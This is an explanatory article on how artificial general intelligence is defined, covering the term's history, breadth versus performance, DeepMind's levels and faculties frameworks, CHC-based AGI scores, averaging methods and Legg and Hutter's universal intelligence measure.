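# Defining general intelligence: breadth, creativity, and how AGI differs from narrow AI

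## Narrow AI, general AI and the origin of the term AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is machine intelligence that can deal with a wide range of problems, as a person can, including problems its makers did not have in mind. Narrow AI, by contrast, performs well only on the task, or small group of tasks, it was built for. A program that can only find tumours in chest X-rays is narrow AI, however good it is at that task. Computer scientists have wanted general machines since the 1950s, and several of the largest AI companies now describe AGI as their goal, but the term still has no agreed definition.

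Much of the disagreement about AGI comes from the word "general". Some people mean that a system can do many things, others that it learns quickly or can apply what it knows in unfamiliar fields. Still others expect it to produce original ideas or do the work people are paid to do. A real system can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

### Some vocabulary

A task is a single kind of job with a recognisable result, such as translating a paragraph or winning a game of chess. A domain is a family of related tasks, such as medicine or board games. A model is the program that machine learning produces. An algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the training examples. The range of those examples is the training distribution. A task inside that range mostly tests what the model has already learned, while a task outside it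 tests whether the model can handle something unfamiliar.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. Scores mean less when the developer has access to the test material beforehand. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* gives the example of o3, an OpenAI model that answered more than a quarter of the questions in a very hard mathematics benchmark. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's development and had access to its questions while building o3.

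A harness is the software around a model that controls its memory, its tools and its interaction with a task, and it can matter as much as the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports the model's scores with two harnesses. With a standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its highest effort setting. With a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, it scored 98.6% at the same setting. At low effort, it scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the other.

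OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier case. In one of the games, no leading model on the public leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the harness let it keep its reasoning. A benchmark score therefore measures a model and its harness together, and it may be impossible to say whether a model can do a task without specifying the harness.

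### Where the term came from

The goal of building general AI is much older than the term "AGI". John McCarthy introduced the words "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College (Tewari, 2026, *Why Rebranding AI as “Superintelligence” is Dumb*). In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*.

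Over the next three decades, the field mostly produced specialized systems. The most famous was IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess and beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that "AGI" caught on among researchers who thought their colleagues had lost sight of the original goal. Ben Goertzel, one of the best known of these researchers, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that in the 1990s people considered anyone who talked about building thinking machines "a nutcase".

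The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" comes from outside this circle, in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. *Nanotechnology and International Security* warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off an uncontrollable arms race. Gubrud defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind, such as running a mine or planning a battle.

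Hardly anyone in AI seems to have noticed. Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects and needed a title. The working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative, since "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense", as he put it in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, says that he did not love the phrase but liked the alternatives less, and that he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years afterwards. (Press accounts vary. Science News dates the term to the mid-20th century, which is right for "artificial intelligence" and some forty years too early for AGI.)

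In the preface to *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) used the new term AGI for research aimed explicitly at engineering general intelligence in the short term. In the opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel contrasted this research with the rest of the field. They described "narrow AI" as programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra or theorem-proving, and granted that some of these programs were extremely successful.

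Gubrud coined the term to name a kind of machine and focused on whose job it could take over. When Goertzel and Legg later coined it again, they were naming a research goal and focused on generality itself. Present-day definitions still divide roughly between these two emphases.

Some researchers disliked the term from the start. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time and is now at the Hertie School in Germany, told Scientific American that it was "a pejorative". In her view, it divided the field into people doing meaningful work and people wasting their time, although several supposedly frivolous projects, including game-playing, later helped the whole field advance. Her complaint about the politics of the word seems fair, but it leaves open whether the distinction between narrow and general AI is real.

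The meaning of AGI has also changed. Early versions of the goal included physical work, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen or fixing a car. Robotics lagged, and according to Science News, most of the field narrowed the goal to tasks a person can do at a computer, and then to the economically valuable ones. A machine could meet the latest definition and still fall well short of the first.

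### Performance and breadth

Performance is how well a system does a given task, usually in comparison with people. Breadth is the range of tasks in which it reaches a stated level of performance. A pocket calculator has superhuman performance and almost no breadth. Musser describes the first large language models (programs that learn from huge quantities of text and produce more of it) as barely articulate, but general. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd classes a bad chess program as narrow and weak, Deep Blue as narrow and strong, and GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, as perhaps general and weak. Most definitions of AGI require a system that is both general and strong.

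Distinguishing breadth from performance prevents the common mistake of treating every superhuman result as a step towards AGI. Making a calculator a thousand times faster does not make it more general. But breadth still depends on a standard of performance, because someone has to decide what counts as being able to do a task. A language model's breadth is enormous if any relevant answer counts, but it shrinks if the answer has to satisfy a specialist, and it may shrink much more in some subjects than in others.

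Both quantities are matters of degree, and Todd concedes that any threshold for calling a system general is ultimately arbitrary. He still argues for drawing the line at the human level, because AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes workers more productive, whereas AI that can do almost everything a person does would be more like an addition to the workforce. His argument leaves open which humans to compare AI with, and on which tasks.

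### Superintelligence, consciousness and "strong AI"

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans across most fields. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1964 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in jefftk, 2026, *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*). Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and so on. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the current term.

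AGI and superintelligence therefore differ in performance. On most definitions, a system that matched people in every area but never surpassed them would be AGI but not superintelligence. Gubrud thought, however, that reproducing human intelligence would in practice probably mean surpassing it, because a machine does not tire, has direct access to fast calculation and databases, and can be copied without twenty years of schooling.

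Everyday usage has blurred the distinction. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence. President Trump added to the confusion on September 29, 2026, when he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In official American documents, the phrase can now cover even the X-ray program. Tewari, a computer scientist, objects that superintelligence already refers specifically to a hypothetical level of ability far beyond that of humans.

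Consciousness, meaning the capacity to have experiences, is also a separate question. Gubrud wrote in 1997 that the machines he had in mind did not have to be "conscious" or have any other competence irrelevant to their use. A mouse may well have experiences along with its modest range of skills, and a machine could conceivably have that range of skills without having experiences.

"Strong AI" is the term most likely to mislead, because it has two meanings. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used it for roughly what people now call AGI, and contrasted it with "narrow AI". The philosopher John Searle used it for the thesis that a computer running the right program would really have a mind, which he argued is false. Goertzel avoided the phrase because of this clash and because he considered its natural opposite, "weak", a needlessly insulting word for a chess computer like Deep Blue.

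### Four hard cases

A system could be narrow in how it learned, in how its makers designed it, or in what it can do. Ordinary examples are narrow in all three ways, but the following cases are narrow in only some of them.

A traditional chess engine is narrow in nearly every respect. Its programmers wrote the rules of chess and a method for scoring positions into the design, and it cannot play draughts. Such an engine may learn nothing from examples, so narrowness cannot be only a matter of training. The laptop that runs the engine is about as general as a machine can be, since it can also run a spreadsheet or a flight simulator. People do not call the engine general for that reason, because a person has to write those other programs, and abilities that a programmer must add by hand do not count as the system's own.

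AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, had a more general design. A single learning procedure started from the rules of a game, improved by playing against itself, and reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. But DeepMind trained it afresh for each game, producing three separate players, and the one that had mastered chess could not play Go. People call AlphaZero general because of its learning procedure, and those who call it narrow are probably thinking of the individual players.

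Kasparov took the stricter view. *Artificial general intelligence is a Rorschach Test* reports his remarks that AlphaZero is "specialized" and works in a "closed system". This looks right even for its training procedure, which depends on fixed rules and a clear result at the end of every game, and so is broad only within one domain. A person who takes up Go after chess can also usually still play chess, whereas each trained instance of AlphaZero plays only one game.

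A simple program could read each request and pass it to one of a thousand specialist programs, for tax returns, chess, Portuguese and so on. Every part would be narrow in its training and design, but the whole would have great breadth under definitions based only on results. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a scheme that grades AI systems by level, deliberately considering what a system can do, not how it does it. As Scientific American points out, their paper gives no number of tasks at which a narrow system becomes a general one, so it is hard to say why a thousand specialists should not count as general.

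The switchboard fails when request number 1,001 arrives and no specialist fits. In an introduction to the AGI field, Pei Wang and Goertzel include in general intelligence the ability to "broadly generalize to fundamentally new areas", which the switchboard lacks. It will also struggle with a job that needs several specialists, such as reading a Portuguese contract and working out the tax due on it. A better router could divide up such jobs and combine the answers, but then much of the general intelligence would be in the router.

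It is also debatable whether the switchboard is one system. In September 2026, some industry leaders greeted GPT-6 Astra as the arrival of AGI. In the argument over that claim, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) warned against crediting one model with what several have done. OpenAI had just disclosed a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which came from a different and more capable internal model. The warning is sound where the systems are separate, but it has less force where one harness joins them and a user deals with the whole. AI products increasingly work this way. Musser notes, for example, that today's language models can call on other programs to cover their weak spots.

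The last case is a language model trained only to predict the next word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual next word more likely. This task is very narrow, but the texts cover a vast range of subjects. The model needs some geography to continue "The capital of Australia is", and being able to add helps it continue a half-finished sum. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the models of the time were already AGI, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas goes further and suggests that mastering language opens the way to broader capacity of every kind. Whether or not these models count as AGI, they show that a narrow training objective can produce broad abilities when the training distribution is broad.

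Kriuk (2026) disputes this in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, arguing that making language models larger yields only "broader narrow intelligence". He accepts that they cover a very wide range of tasks, but argues that people still have to adapt them through prompts and further training, and that they cannot change their own structure to suit a problem. For example, a language model cannot turn itself into a decision tree when one would suit the problem better. The point about human help is serious, and it is close to the one illustrated by the example of the chess engine's laptop. The structural requirement seems too strict, because people do not rebuild their brains for each problem either, and nobody considers them narrow for that reason.

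On balance, "narrow" works best as a description of a system's abilities. AlphaZero's players are narrow even though its design is versatile, while a language model has broad abilities despite being trained on a single task. It remains unsettled whether the abilities that matter are those a system already has or its capacity to gain new ones.

### Five families of definition

The definitions in use today answer that question in different ways, and most of them belong to one of five families.

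- Breadth definitions require a system to match people across most mental tasks; the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whom Todd quotes, sets the bar at "nearly all of the cognitive things that humans do".
- Efficient-learning definitions concern the road to a skill more than the skill itself, and ARC Prize accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.
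- Transfer definitions, such as that of Wang and Goertzel, look at how far a system's competence extends into areas that are new to it.
- Creativity definitions add that a general intelligence must produce ideas that are both new and valuable, a quality Goertzel found missing when he used GPT-6 Astra, as he told Musser.
- Paid-work definitions measure a system against the labour market, as OpenAI's charter does with "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

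## Breadth measured against human abilities

Under breadth definitions, a system is general to the extent that it can do what people can do. Some researchers doubt that human ability is itself general, but it can serve as a yardstick either way. Applying such a definition requires deciding which abilities count, which people to compare the system with, and how to combine the results. The last decision can change the result considerably, as two published ways of combining the same ten scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 give 58% and 24%.

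### The "Levels of AGI" grid

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, set out "Levels of AGI", Google DeepMind's scheme for grading AI systems. They reviewed nine earlier definitions, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and concluded that a good one should include both performance and breadth. It should cover mental tasks, including learning new skills, without requiring a body. It should also be based on what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to work, because legal or social obstacles can keep a capable system out of use.

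The resulting grid has six rows for performance and two columns for breadth. The examples date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | n/a | calculator software | crowdworkers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | none yet |
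| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | none yet; this would be superintelligence |

From level 2 upwards, "Levels of AGI" compares a system with adults who have the skill in question. For example, it would compare a system's written English only with that of fluent, literate adults. A system earns a level by reaching it on most tasks, and it may do much better on some. The paper judged the leading chatbots of September 2023 to be Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them "Emerging AGI" overall.

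Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no test for the grid. They left open which tasks belong in the "general" column, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be required. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since people do not perform consistently across all tasks either. A sceptic can refute a claim to a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot. Confirming the claim is harder because testers have to keep adding new tasks until the remaining failures are too unusual to matter.

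The grid also treats breadth more coarsely than performance. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that generality comes in degrees, and that regulators need to know the degree to forecast a system's impact. They propose six steps:

- G.0: no ability in any domain
- G.1: one task, such as a single game
- G.2: a family of closely related tasks, such as board games
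- G.3: several domains that call on different mental abilities
- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains
- G.5: all of them

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as G.1 and a Waymo self-driving car as G.2, although both would sit in the "narrow" column of the DeepMind grid. The scale also helps with AlphaZero, whose individual players look like G.1 while its learning procedure looks like G.2. It is less useful for language models, because they rate both ChatGPT-3.5, which could only chat, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could also operate a computer, as G.3. Without a list of human domains, nobody can tell whether a system has reached "the majority" of them.

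### Ten domains and a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Hendrycks, Song and 31 colleagues, defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth and performance. As Todd points out, the paper replaced vague talk about "a wide range" of tasks with a list of abilities.

The standard is one person, though a rather idealised one, so a system does not need the combined knowledge of every specialist. According to the paper, a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything in the tests, which is more than a college degree implies. Plenty of well-educated adults could not answer one sample question, which asks for the value of *k* that makes the integral of *kxe*<sup>−2*x*</sup> from zero to infinity equal to 1.

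The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists built from about a century of mental test results. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and scores on some tests correlate more strongly than the rest. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a small number of underlying factors that would explain this pattern. CHC theory arranges the factors in three layers, with general intelligence, or *g*, at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow this scheme. Kevin McGrew, who combined the theories that make up CHC, is a coauthor of the paper.

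*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten AI domains defined by Hendrycks and colleagues with McGrew's list of sixteen broad human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six of the abilities, mostly physical or sensory ones such as smell, touch and bodily movement. They split long-term storage and retrieval into two domains and merged processing speed and reaction time into one, so the remaining ten abilities do not correspond one to one with the AI domains.

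Each domain carries 10% of the total "AGI Score":

| Domain | Examples of tasks | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | everyday physics, history, current affairs | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | finding typos, answering questions about a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | logic puzzles, planning a trip, inferring a hidden sorting rule | 0% | 7% |
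| Working memory | reversing a list, following a long film | 2% | 4% or 5% |
| Long-term memory storage | recalling yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | rotating shapes mentally, generating a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | transcribing speech, repeating a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
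| Speed | quick sums, reaction times, drawing circles with a mouse | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57% or 58%** |

These are descriptions of tasks with illustrative examples rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the exact questions. The paper also recommends rephrasing questions to catch models that have memorised answers. But two graders can reach different totals.

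The two totals for GPT-5 differ by one percentage point because of its working memory score. The paper's summary table lists that score as 5%, for a total of 58%. The detailed table lists 2% for text, 0% for sound, 1% for images and 1% for combining them, which add up to 4%, for a total of 57%. The website Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the paper also uses 57%.

### A jagged profile

GPT-4 scored zero in four domains: reasoning, long-term memory storage, vision and hearing. GPT-5 scored zero only in long-term memory storage. By the lower total, GPT-5 gained 30 points, including ten from vision and hearing combined, seven from reasoning and six from mathematics. It did no better than GPT-4 in long-term memory storage, memory retrieval or speed.

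Researchers call this kind of very uneven ability a jagged profile. Hendrycks and colleagues add that products often hide the weak areas with workarounds, which they call "capability contortions", and argue that these create a brittle illusion of generality. For example, a model that cannot store new memories can reread a huge amount of text for every request, and a model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. But rereading takes a lot of computation and fails when a job involves weeks of accumulated detail.

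There seems to be no published AGI Score for any 2026 model, and in August 2026 the paper's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Other tests suggest that models' abilities remain uneven. In the Chinese trade press, 吴 (2026) collected results for GPT-6 Astra in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When will AGI really have arrived?"). The model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office work.

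Such figures are weaker evidence of a jagged profile than they look. The two tests differ in difficulty, and without human results for both, we cannot tell whether 41.4% is below what a typical adult would score. The figures also translate poorly into an AGI Score, which measures how much of the human range a system covers and ignores any ability above that range. GPT-5 already has the full 10% for mathematics, so GPT-6 Astra's much greater mathematical ability would add nothing.

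### The averaging problem

Suppose a system scores 90% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is (9 × 90 + 0) / 10 = 81%, which makes the system look close to general intelligence. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 because one score is 0, so by that measure the system appears to have made no progress.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, but they acknowledge that a system with no long-term memory storage could score 90% and still be severely limited by a form of "amnesia". They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. They also compare the mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which fits oddly with a method that lets strong parts make up for weak ones.

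Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter calculation. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*. With each score written as a number *s* between 0 and 1, the formula for ten domains is:

AGI<sub>*p*</sub> = [(*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + *s*<sub>2</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>10</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / 10]<sup>1/*p*</sup>

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down further. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. In the example above, the result falls from 81% at *p* = 1 to 73% at *p* = ½ and 0 at *p* = 0. Fourati averages the result over every *p* from −1 to 1 and treats this average as a measure of how coherent, or balanced, a system's abilities are.

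| Model | *p* = 1 | *p* = ½ | *p* = 0 | *p* = −½ | *p* = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%, even though one of its scores is zero, because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth to keep the formula from breaking down. This substitution has a large effect because the tenth root of one millionth is about a quarter, not close to zero. The coherence score is less sensitive to the substitution and would be about 22% with a true zero.

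The coherence score is very sensitive to small amounts of ability, however, and GPT-5's 24% mostly reflects its zero in memory storage. If that zero rose to 1% of the human level, its coherence score would rise to about 36%. Fourati also considers a speculative "GPT-6?" that scores 30% in memory storage and matches GPT-5 on everything else. The ordinary average would rise only from 58% to 61%, while the coherence score would rise to about 55%.

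That zero depends partly on how Hendrycks and colleagues divided the domains. If they had kept storage and retrieval together, as McGrew does, GPT-5 would have scored 20% in the combined domain and its coherence score would again have been about 55%. If they had also followed McGrew in keeping reaction time separate, GPT-5 would still have had a zero, because it scored nothing for reaction time. Fourati finds the same effect inside the domains. When he takes geometric means of the subtests, GPT-5's hearing score falls from 60% to almost nothing and its reasoning score from 70% to 19%. He concludes that the published domain scores are inflated. It seems at least as likely that almost anyone would score zero on something if the abilities were divided finely enough.

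People with disabilities make the difficulty clearer. A deaf mathematician could score at most 88% on the ordinary average and would have a geometric mean of zero, but nobody would say she lacks general intelligence. A person who could not form new memories would have much more trouble with almost everything. Fourati is right that some abilities support many others, and that an average hides this. But his formula wrongly treats all ten as equally indispensable.

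Fourati supports the coherence score by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored roughly 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult test of abstract reasoning. These results are closer to the model's coherence score of 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because ARC-AGI-2 tests one kind of ability and a harder or easier test would have produced a different match.

Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to weight the domains equally, at 10% each, to emphasise breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Changing the weights has a moderate effect on GPT-5's total. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, the total would fall from 57% to about 51%. If memory storage were left out, the total would be about 63%. The type of average affects the total much more than any modest change in the weights.

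A system that scores 100% in every domain scores 100% on all of these averages, so the choice of average doesn't change the definition's threshold for AGI. The dispute is about how far systems below that threshold are from reaching it, which is what people usually want to know.

### Ten faculties and no total

Google DeepMind's more recent framework avoids the averaging problem by not averaging across abilities. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), including Morris and Legg, divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues expect that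 a serious weakness in any of the ten would leave a system unable to do some things that most people can do.

Unlike the 2025 list, this list of faculties has separate categories for attention, learning and metacognition, but not for mathematics or reading. Speed is not a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but the authors still want evaluators to measure it.

They propose to test systems in three stages:

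1. Give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that it cannot have seen them in training, and an independent party should check them.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms, and publish the ten results as a profile.

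The human sample is the main improvement. Burnell and colleagues say that earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lacked robust comparisons with people. Percentiles would also put tests of different difficulty on a common scale, which the GPT-6 Astra figures lack.

Under the 2023 grid, a Competent system had to match the median person who already had a given skill. The new framework compares systems with the general adult population, which is a far easier standard to meet in something like Portuguese or organic chemistry. However, one of the framework's profiles is above the median in all ten faculties, and few people have such a profile. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would (½¹⁰ = 1/1,024). Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share must be higher, but it is surely well under half.

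The profiles in the paper are hypothetical, so the framework has not yet shown anything about real systems. Good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in March in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and at the same time launched a competition on the data science platform Kaggle to build the missing tests.

### Human tests, machine minds

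A more basic objection is that a machine may pass a test for a different reason than a person would. A short test can stand in for a much broader ability in people because psychologists have found that the two go together. But repeating a string of digits, for example, strains human memory, while a language model can copy the digits from its input. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that tests from psychology might not measure the same things in computers, and that researchers should check this before using them.

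GPT-5's profile shows why the warning matters. It has full marks in mathematics but no ability to store memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy adult. The correlations that justify CHC theory come from people, so the theory's long record of success with them does not automatically carry over to AI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) makes the reverse complaint about much of the field, that AI researchers have debated "general intelligence" largely without reference to the psychologists who had already defined it.

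Hendrycks and colleagues offer a partial answer by citing research in which many abilities of AI systems rise together with the amount of computation used in training. Machines may therefore have something like a common factor as well, though it could simply be a measure of scale. Their better defence is that the tests remain useful as a checklist even if the theory behind them does not apply, because a system that cannot remember yesterday's conversation has a real gap, whatever causes it.

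*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly separates CHC theory, which was not designed to judge AI, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests and weight the results. It says evaluators should disclose those decisions. It also finds the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues ambiguous about whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it through each task.

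The same uncertainty applies to the harness. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long inputs and search tools as ways of covering up a weak memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and it may be impossible to separate them. They concede that this is a little like saying that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Whether a 2026 system still scores zero for memory could depend on which view is adopted. For example, a harness preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning on ARC-AGI-3, which Burnell and colleagues' approach would count as memory and Hendrycks and colleagues' would count as a way of covering up the lack of it.

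### How much invention counts

The 2025 list barely includes creativity. Hendrycks and colleagues mention it in their definition of auditory processing, as the capacity to "work creatively" with sounds, but none of the five auditory tests involves composing anything. The tests cover distinguishing speech sounds, transcribing speech, speaking naturally, keeping a rhythm and judging simple musical patterns.

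The closest thing to a test of invention is fluency, a part of long-term memory retrieval worth 6% of the total score. Its tasks include listing as many uses of a pencil as possible and suggesting ways to get a reluctant child to school. But they also include naming objects in a slideshow and listing palindromes, so new ideas account for less than 6%. Fluency is defined as the speed and ease of producing ideas, with no mention of originality. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each scored 4% out of 6%. Writing and image generation are worth 3% each, but their sample tasks, such as writing a paragraph on the benefits of exercise or generating a picture of a golden retriever in a park, require competence more than originality.

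Morris and colleagues listed creativity among the things a future AGI benchmark should measure. Burnell and colleagues decided against making it a separate faculty, arguing that judgments of quality are subjective and that producing new and good things may just be part of intelligent behaviour. They would instead measure some of its ingredients, including knowledge, problem solving and the ability to switch between ways of thinking.

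A system could therefore reach 100% on the 2025 list without having had an important new idea. This fits the standard that Hendrycks and colleagues chose, since most well-educated adults have not had one either.

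## Whether any intelligence is general

The scores in the previous section all compare AI with people, which is convenient but assumes that human abilities are a fair sample of what a mind could do. Some researchers have looked for a definition of breadth that does not mention humans. Others have concluded that human intelligence is not general and that AI does not need to be either.

### Universal intelligence

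The best-known definition that does not refer to humans comes from Shane Legg, who had earlier suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they reviewed how psychologists had defined human intelligence, condensed the common elements into the ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed this as a formula.

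In their framework, an agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing keys, and an environment is whatever it interacts with. In each round, the environment supplies an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and earns a reward if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one every time. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess. The agent can work out the goal from the rewards, so nobody has to explain it.

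The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is:

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*∈*E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> × *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>

- *E* is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *μ* is one of these environments, and Σ means adding up the results for all of them.
- *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup> is the total reward that agent *π* can expect to collect in environment *μ*, a number from 0 to 1.
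- *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Computer scientists call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program length halves it.

The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward agents for reasoning this way.

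Some of the results look sensible. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude learning program that records which actions led to reward after which observations scores higher. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, has the maximum score. It considers every possible environment, and no real computer could run it. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses, so they thought some machine-learning algorithms might not be far behind people.

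### Simple in which language?

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, and their shortest programs are one, two and three bits long. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist collects the full reward of 1 in environment A and nothing in the others, so it scores 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. A generalist collects 0.5 in every environment and scores (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) × 0.5 = 0.4375. The specialist scores higher because its one environment is the simplest and so carries the most weight. As with the arithmetic mean in the previous section, a high score in one place can make up for complete failure elsewhere.

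The length of a program also depends on the programming language. In a different language, the shortest program for A might take three bits and the one for C only one:

| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| Second language | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.4375 |

Now the generalist wins easily, although neither agent has changed.

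Legg and Hutter were aware of the problem but expected that switching between two simple languages would hardly matter for highly intelligent machines. A program can translate one language into the other, so the switch can change *K* only by a limited number of bits. But a difference of two bits was enough to reverse the ranking above, and Legg and Hutter acknowledged that nobody had found a uniquely natural language.

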